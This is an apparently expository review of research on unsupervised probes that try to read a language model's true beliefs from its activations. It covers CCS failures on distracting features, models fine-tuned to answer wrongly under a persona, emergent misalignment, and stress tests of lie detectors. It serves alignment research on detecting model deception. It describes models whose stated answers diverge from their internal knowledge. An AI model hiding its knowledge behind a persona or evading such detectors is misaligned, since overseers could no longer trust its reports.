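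½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_M − μ_P)²]

Here M stands for the mathematics scores, P for the politics scores, and μ for an average. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and close to 100% if only the mathematics scores vary.

Every unsupervised method and every method that used easy labels stayed below 60%, even though some of them ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. CCS mostly separated the mathematics from the politics, so the subject of the question had the same effect as "Banana". If a probe's scores have a variance of 1 within each subject and the two subjects' averages are 6 apart, the variation within mathematics contributes 0.5 of a total variance of 10, or 5%.

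Bootstrapped prompting failed differently. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the method ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels on the mathematics questions still tracked correctness. The same set of labels can thus follow truth on one kind of question and political leaning on another, which a test on mathematics alone would not reveal.

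In Canavan and colleagues' last dataset, an AI agent carried out tasks on a computer and sometimes also downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. The methods had to rank safe sequences of commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, and it did so only on the 70-billion-parameter model (87%, compared with 67% on the smaller one). The unsupervised methods had done poorly even with balanced training data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to salient features such as the length of the answer.

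### Why the ensembles helped only partly

To use features other than the most salient one, Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 predictors, which were either random probes or the first principal components. They added up the predictors' scores and tried two ways of weighting them.

The first was consensus, in which the team added the predictors one at a time and gave each a weight of +1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This prevents the predictors from cancelling one another out, but it can strengthen whatever feature is already most salient.

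Suppose the activations contain truth and an unrelated salient feature, and each of 256 random probes gives both small random weights. If the salient feature always determines whether a probe agrees with the ensemble, its weights all have the same sign and sum to about 204 times the typical size of one weight (256 × 0.8). The weights on truth have random signs, so they mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 16 times the typical size (√256). The ensemble then weights the salient feature about 13 times as heavily as truth.

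Principal components don't have this problem, but their scores are uncorrelated, so each new component may agree with the ensemble on about half of the examples. In that case, its sign is almost arbitrary.

The other way of setting the weights used easy labels. The team measured how well each predictor ranked true number comparisons above false ones, and gave larger weights to the better predictors. Under their formula, a predictor that ranks them correctly 90% of the time gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but one at 60% gets only 2.7 times. The rule therefore works well only if some predictor from the hard data also clearly separates true number comparisons from false ones.

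This method comes close to Burns's plan, because it lists candidates without labels and then uses outside information to favour one. But it blends the candidates into a single linear probe, so they can no longer be tested separately. Canavan and colleagues focus on the accuracy of the ensembles, not of the 128 or 256 predictors inside them, so we can't tell from the failures whether truth was missing from the list or the weights failed to pick it out.

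The ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR, which suggests that the components there included a useful predictor. They didn't help on Civil Comments. Rescaling the predictors to equal variance made the results worse on the mathematics problems with the professor.

### Stability under rewording

VINC-S, EleutherAI's extension of the top principal component method, uses the fact that paraphrases share a truth value. If "Cats are mammals" is true, so is "A cat is a kind of mammal". The researchers write several paraphrases of each statement, calculate the variance of a direction's scores across them, and average this variance over all the statements. VINC-S subtracts the average as a penalty from the terms that reward large scores and opposite scores within a pair. It can also add a term for labelled examples. As in ordinary principal component analysis, the best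 direction is the top eigenvector of a matrix.

Penalising a probe for scoring paraphrases differently should remove features that depend only on wording. If every film review appeared once with "Banana" and once with "Shed", a direction that tracks the added word would give the same review two very different scores. But political leaning, toxicity and human opinion don't change when someone rephrases a statement, so the penalty doesn't affect them. Paraphrases can therefore rule out only the candidates that are easiest to recognise as irrelevant.

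The gain was small. EleutherAI trained the probes on easier questions, in contexts where its fine-tuned models answered correctly, then tested them on harder questions in contexts where the models made mistakes. Averaged over all layers, the best settings ranked a true statement above a false one 64.8% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the mean-difference direction and 61.1% for an equivalent of the top principal component method. The best settings all rewarded variance and ignored consistency, so the paraphrase penalty may not explain much of the gain. EleutherAI wrote only that it "might be slightly useful", and called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful.

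Using several prompt templates instead of one doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two approaches on IMDB, BoolQ and DBpedia and found no major effect.

Sadiekh and colleagues measured stability in another way, with CCS probes for harmful and safe statements on 16 models. They put "Yes" and "No" after each harmful statement and after its safe counterpart, then checked whether the probe's four outputs were compatible. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

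p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

The index is high when a probe accepts both a statement and its opposite, or rejects both. If each "No" value is 1 minus the "Yes" value, "Yes" values of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of 0.77, and "Yes" values of 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20. The other measure, polar consistency, compares the output for "Yes" after one statement with the output for "No" after its opposite.

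In one dataset, the two sides of each pair differed only by the word "not", while another dataset also included pairs with quite different wording. For models with at least two billion parameters, the average difference between these datasets was 0.073 on the contradiction index and 0.030 on polar consistency. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" produced much larger differences, of 0.322 and 0.274. The outputs therefore depended more on the meaning of the pairs than on their wording.

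This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many candidate features there are. Sadiekh and colleagues averaged ten CCS runs, which would hide a split like the one between "Banana" and sentiment. Two datasets could also give similar averages even if their directions differed. And the probes reached 75% accuracy in only 28% of the larger models' layers, so in many layers they hadn't clearly distinguished harmful from safe statements.

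### New candidates or a new order

The explanation seems to differ between experiments. "Banana" and "Shed" introduced a new candidate feature, because the standard prompts contained neither word. Sentiment remained a candidate, but the new feature often ranked first. The professor's answer in the mathematics problems was also a new candidate. The instructions to interpret questions literally probably changed only the order of the existing candidates, at least on CommonClaim. On LIAR, a different request didn't change the order enough to matter for most methods.

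A more direct test would compare whole lists of candidates for the same questions. It could work as follows:

1. Run the same questions with two prompts, A and B, and record the activations for both.
2. Collect several candidates for each prompt, for example from many CCS runs or from the leading eigenvectors, and merge those that give nearly the same answers.
3. Take a candidate found only with prompt B and write down its answer to every question.
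4. Train a new probe on the activations from prompt A, using those answers as labels. Test it on questions that it didn't see in training.

If the new probe can predict the candidate's answers, the information was already present with prompt A, and prompt B only made it easier to find. If it can't, prompt B probably created the candidate, although a linear probe could also fail because the model stores the information nonlinearly with prompt A. The new probe should do no better than chance for "Banana" and "Shed", which makes them a useful check on the method.

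The test has to focus on questions where the candidates disagree. Suppose the candidate from prompt B gives the same answers as a known candidate from prompt A on 900 out of 1,000 questions. A probe that copied the known candidate would score 90% but be wrong on all of the remaining 100 questions. Only success on those 100 would show that the candidate from prompt B was already present with prompt A. The researcher should also check that the new probe has a low CCS loss with prompt A, since information can be readable without satisfying the consistency test.

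Laurito and colleagues used labelled probes to do the equivalent of step 4 for one candidate, the correct answer. Their probes could still read it with random words added and without the literal instructions. Neither they nor Canavan and colleagues report the same test for the other candidates. Repeating the test with ten or a hundred prompts would show whether the merged list stops growing.

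## Personas and stated opinions

If probes keep finding new truth-like features as prompts change, personas are a likely reason. Any person's opinions pass the consistency test about as well as the truth does, and a model could in principle represent the opinions of millions of people.

Burns answered with the Bill Gates argument, that a model has little use for a particular person's view unless the prompt mentions that person. Burns still allowed that a model might infer which personas are most likely to have written a text and simulate all those that are likely enough at the same time. Even then, it would simulate only a few personas for any one text.

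Farquhar and colleagues disagree. Internet text comes from people with different politics, cultures and superstitions, and from many famous people, so features for all of their beliefs would help a model predict it. In the online post where they suggested that some features appear only with a specific prompt, they added that the personas don't have to be human. A very capable AI system might represent a near copy of itself that is wrong about one point, since imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. The copy's beliefs would match the system's own on almost every question a researcher could check.

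The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. Burns argues for a limit on how many viewpoints a model represents on one prompt, while the reply is mostly about the total over all prompts, so both could be right. Burns's plan would still work with a huge total if the list of viewpoints for each prompt were short and always included the model's own belief. It would fail if the list included that belief for some prompts but not others.

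*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes an argument by Joshi and colleagues that models group the personas in their training text into truthful and untruthful ones. This could also keep the number of truth-like features down, because one feature for each group would cover many speakers. Those features wouldn't be enough to predict what the untruthful personas say, though, because a flat-earther and an astrologer are wrong about different things.

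### An opinion written into the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised probes would find a character's opinion instead of the right answer. They used film reviews and introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies. They followed each review with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then the question "What do you think?" One half of the contrast pair ended with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative".

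On Chinchilla, CCS, k-means and the top principal component method all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The researchers don't give the exact share of CCS probes that did this, but the 50 runs did not split into two groups, whereas they had with "Banana" and "Shed". One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this result on both Chinchilla and T5-11B. On T5-FLAN-XXL it took about five, such as "She is sure you also think it is positive", and even then the CCS probes were more divided.

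The activations separated mainly by Alice's opinion when plotted along their three directions of greatest variation, and each of those groups still separated by the review's sentiment. So there were at least two candidate features, and Alice's opinion was the stronger one.

It is less clear that the stronger feature has anything to do with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature could give the same results by registering only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match. Such a feature would not involve anyone's beliefs. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so her answer is the natural way to finish "I think it is", and the probes may have found which ending the model predicted.

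### A character who avoids one answer

In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues left Alice's answer to the tested question out of the prompt, which made simple word-matching impossible. They used the topic questions from DBpedia and included three worked examples in the prompt. In these, Alice chose the right topic for a text about an album but the wrong topic for two texts about companies. They also explained in the prompt that she is an anti-capitalist who never wants to say "Company". Half of the test texts were about companies.

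In this experiment, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the other two methods mostly predicted the correct ones. CCS did well on the remaining texts, so these probes had not simply failed. A plot of the activations showed four clusters that could be divided by either the correct choice or Alice's.

Over the whole dataset, Alice is right on half the texts and wrong on the other half, so her answers are uncorrelated with the correct ones. Burns's proposed search for a second feature uncorrelated with the first could therefore have found both features.

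But the experiment is a flawed test of whether a probe finds truth or opinion. Each text ended with a sentence of the form "Alice says 'Choice 2'". If Alice would say "Choice 2", that sentence is true, even when choice 2 is the wrong topic. So a probe that predicted her answers might have been detecting whether the last sentence was true.

The effect also appeared in only one of six models, which is weak evidence that probes readily pick up a character's implied opinions. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes were accurate with and without the anti-capitalist Alice. On T5-11B, they seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result on any of three other models, where CCS stayed accurate.

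### Speakers whose politics the model had to infer

The DeepMind team also looked for a more natural case. They built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs. If the model inferred the speaker's politics and represented the speaker's beliefs, CCS might find those beliefs.

It didn't. The team got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy, and reported this in their online post with several possible explanations:

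- The hypothesis was wrong.
- Chinchilla, which they used for most of this work, was not capable enough to notice the pattern. They thought this moderately likely.
- Their code had a bug, which they also thought moderately likely.
- The search had found no robust directions at all. They thought this likely.
- The probes didn't carry over from the training statements to the ones used for interpreting them. They were sure that this had happened, and it may have caused the result.

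After the experiment, most of the team still put the chance that the original hypothesis was right at about 90 to 95%, and one member put it at 75%. These estimates were all lower than before the experiment, but they still seem too high for a hypothesis whose most direct test failed. The test was also too poor to count for much in Burns's favor. Political leaning did distract probes in the 2026 tests on LIAR, but there it was a property of the statement, and nobody checked whether the probes tracked what a left-wing or right-wing speaker would believe.

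### Models trained to give two answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided having to guess a speaker's beliefs by training those beliefs into the model. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "341 + 25 = 466" true, while Alice calls it false.

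The researchers trained probes on labeled prompts that mentioned Alice and applied them to prompts that mentioned Bob. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn either, but the two differ on Bob's. In the middle layers, probes mostly still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, even though the model was about to output Bob's answer. In later layers, they sometimes gave the model's output instead.

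To summarise this, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores. It recovered 75% when the researchers trained the probe only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, where it scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

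A last-layer probe trained with correct labels identified the truth almost as well when the model answered as Bob (0.862) as when it answered as Alice (0.867). The model also computes Bob's answer on his prompts, since it outputs that answer, and probes trained on Bob's answers could read it. The activations on Bob's prompts therefore contain both answers, so a model can adopt a persona without losing the correct one.

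This supports Burns's hope that truth will be on the list whatever the persona, but it is weaker evidence about how many other viewpoints are on it. Bob's mistakes depend on simple properties of a sentence, such as whether it contains a word like "not" or "never", and a model probably represents many of those properties anyway. A probe can therefore read Bob's answer from them even if the model has no separate feature for his beliefs.

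The unsupervised probes did worse when trained on both characters, although the truth was no harder to read from the model's activations. On Bob's hard questions, CCS recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the examples, including Bob's. Its score fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. The top principal component method fell from 54% of the gap to 36%. Mallen and colleagues don't say which features the worse probes found. They may have found Bob's answers or some mixture of the character's name and the last word of the text.

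Models can also represent two viewpoints without special training. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used short stories in which a character may be mistaken about what has happened. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, linear probes could read both whether a belief was right from the character's point of view and whether it was right from the narrator's. This result fits Burns's argument well, since the story mentions the character, but it doesn't show whether the model would represent the views of someone the story doesn't mention.

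### One direction whose answers depend on context

One direction can give different answers in different contexts, so the experiments so far may not mean that each persona has its own direction. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this by putting a premise before a claim. In one dataset, the premise is that somebody has described a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and the claim is "The children are wet". The researchers compared a probe's output for the claim under five conditions: with the premise, with the premise called incorrect, with an unrelated premise, with random characters in place of the premise, and with no premise.

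Suppose the probe gives the claim a probability of 0.3 on its own and 0.8 after the premise, so the premise effect is 0.5. If an unrelated premise raises the output to 0.4, the error is 0.1, or a fifth of the premise effect. A probe that measured only truth would have an error of zero here.

In Llama 2 and OLMo models, the probes generally responded to relevant premises, as they should, but they also responded to irrelevant ones. The kinds of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. Moving the premise's activation along the probe's direction changed where the later claim fell on that direction, so the model seems to use the direction to draw inferences, not just to record their results.

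Premises labelled incorrect in the text matter for personas because a model could represent either the speaker's viewpoint or its own. It could treat the premise as false because of that label, or rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. The same direction could express either viewpoint. Schouten and colleagues avoided texts about named people, but accept that they can't separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones.

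*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* trained factuality probes on Gemma 3 27B and replayed long conversations in which the AI claims to be conscious or describes itself as a god. The probes came to rank wrong answers above right ones on questions related to the conversation, but their scores stayed roughly stable on general science questions. When the conversation was an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth. A science fiction story, presented as a story, had a much weaker effect.

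One explanation is that the model has a single direction for "true according to the current speaker" and reuses it for every role. The number of directions would then stay the same as the model plays more personas, even though the number of different sets of answers grows. This would be a bigger problem for Burns's plan than the number of directions suggests, because a search during the conversation might return a short list of candidates, none of which gives the model's ordinary answer.

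### Truth directions across fifteen personas

Two studies from 2026 each looked at many personas. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

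Playing a persona changed what the models said much more than it changed the truth direction. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately on 30 personas, then trained a new truth probe on each version. At layer 30, the new directions had a cosine of about 0.97 with the original. At layer 56 the change was larger, and two other kinds of training changed the direction more:

| Training | Cosine with the original truth direction | Rise in the score of relevant false statements | Share of false claims defended when challenged |
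| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-character answers | 0.82 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% |

(The scores run from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. Emergent misalignment is what happens when narrow training, here on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The rise in its row is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.)

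Each version of the model still had its own truth direction, so a rotated direction isn't an extra candidate. But the rotation does mean that a list of candidates made before such training may not apply after it.

Sturgeon and colleagues also found a second direction, shared by all the personas. They trained a probe to tell the false statements people of an era believed from those they would have rejected. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003. The direction could be a feature for what somebody from that era would say, or for old-fashioned or plausible-sounding claims. The researchers didn't test it on contrast pairs, so whether it is truth-like remains open.

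von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used 15 personas who contradict basic facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. In one test, they put both the persona's false answer and the assistant's correct one after the same persona prompt, and checked which one a probe ranked higher. In another, the prompt described a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but might not say so. In a third, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction.

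These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe always ranked correct answers higher and 0 that it never did:

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Same persona prompt | Private false belief | Formatting instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
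| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four probes all used labels, and they would mostly agree on ordinary questions. The personas and instructions make them disagree, because telling the truth is then no longer the same as following instructions or giving the most likely answer. A model therefore has several features that an unsupervised search could confuse with truth, even without counting the beliefs of individual characters.

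The last probe, the team's own, uses a single direction. Averaged over 15 personas, it ranked the assistant's usual answer above the persona's in nearly all cases, and its average also stayed above 0.90 on both Gemma models. The truth direction evidently doesn't have to change with every persona. However, finding it required labels and examples in which the model was instructed to answer incorrectly.

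This is hard to reconcile with the reversed answers in long conversations. Both studies tested Gemma 3 27B, and the long-conversation study also trained its probe on examples with reversed answers. The main remaining difference may be conversation length. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, and say that personas that develop over many turns still need testing.

### What a count would look like

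No published study appears to have counted how many candidate truth-like features are found as personas are added. Sturgeon and colleagues came closest. They trained 30 persona-specific probes, but used the same statements with the same true and false labels for all of them. The probes could therefore show whether the direction representing truth changed with the persona, but not whether a persona's opinions, such as Darwin's, had a separate direction.

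Two curves would help settle the argument. The first would show how many personas' views appear among the candidates as the set of personas grows, using a single neutral prompt that names nobody. If Burns is right, this curve should level off almost at once, with perhaps truth and general human opinion among the candidates. If Farquhar and colleagues are right that models routinely track many groups, it should keep rising.

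For the second, the researcher would add a new persona to the prompt each time and merge the candidates from all the prompts so far. Suppose a model always represents truth and general human opinion. The merged list could then grow in three ways:

| How the model handles personas | Directions after 1, 15 and 100 personas | Sets of answers after 1, 15 and 100 personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It represents none of their beliefs | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
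| It reuses one direction for the current speaker | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 17, 102 |
| It has a direction for each persona | 3, 17, 102 | 3, 17, 102 |

Farquhar and colleagues would expect the last row. The middle row would partly support both sides, and it shows why a study should report directions and answers separately. Burns's plan could work in any of the three cases, as long as each prompt's own list had at most a few entries and always included truth.

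A first attempt could use the questions that von Klinski and colleagues published, about 100 for each of their personas. The result would depend heavily on which questions are used. If two personas disagree on only two questions in 100, a rule that merges candidates with at least 95% agreement will count them as one, and the curve will flatten even though the personas differ. The curve could also rise for reasons unrelated to personas, since "Banana" and "Shed" produced a new candidate without any persona, and adding 100 pairs of random words might produce 100 more. A rising curve would be evidence about personas only if it rose faster than the curve for random words.
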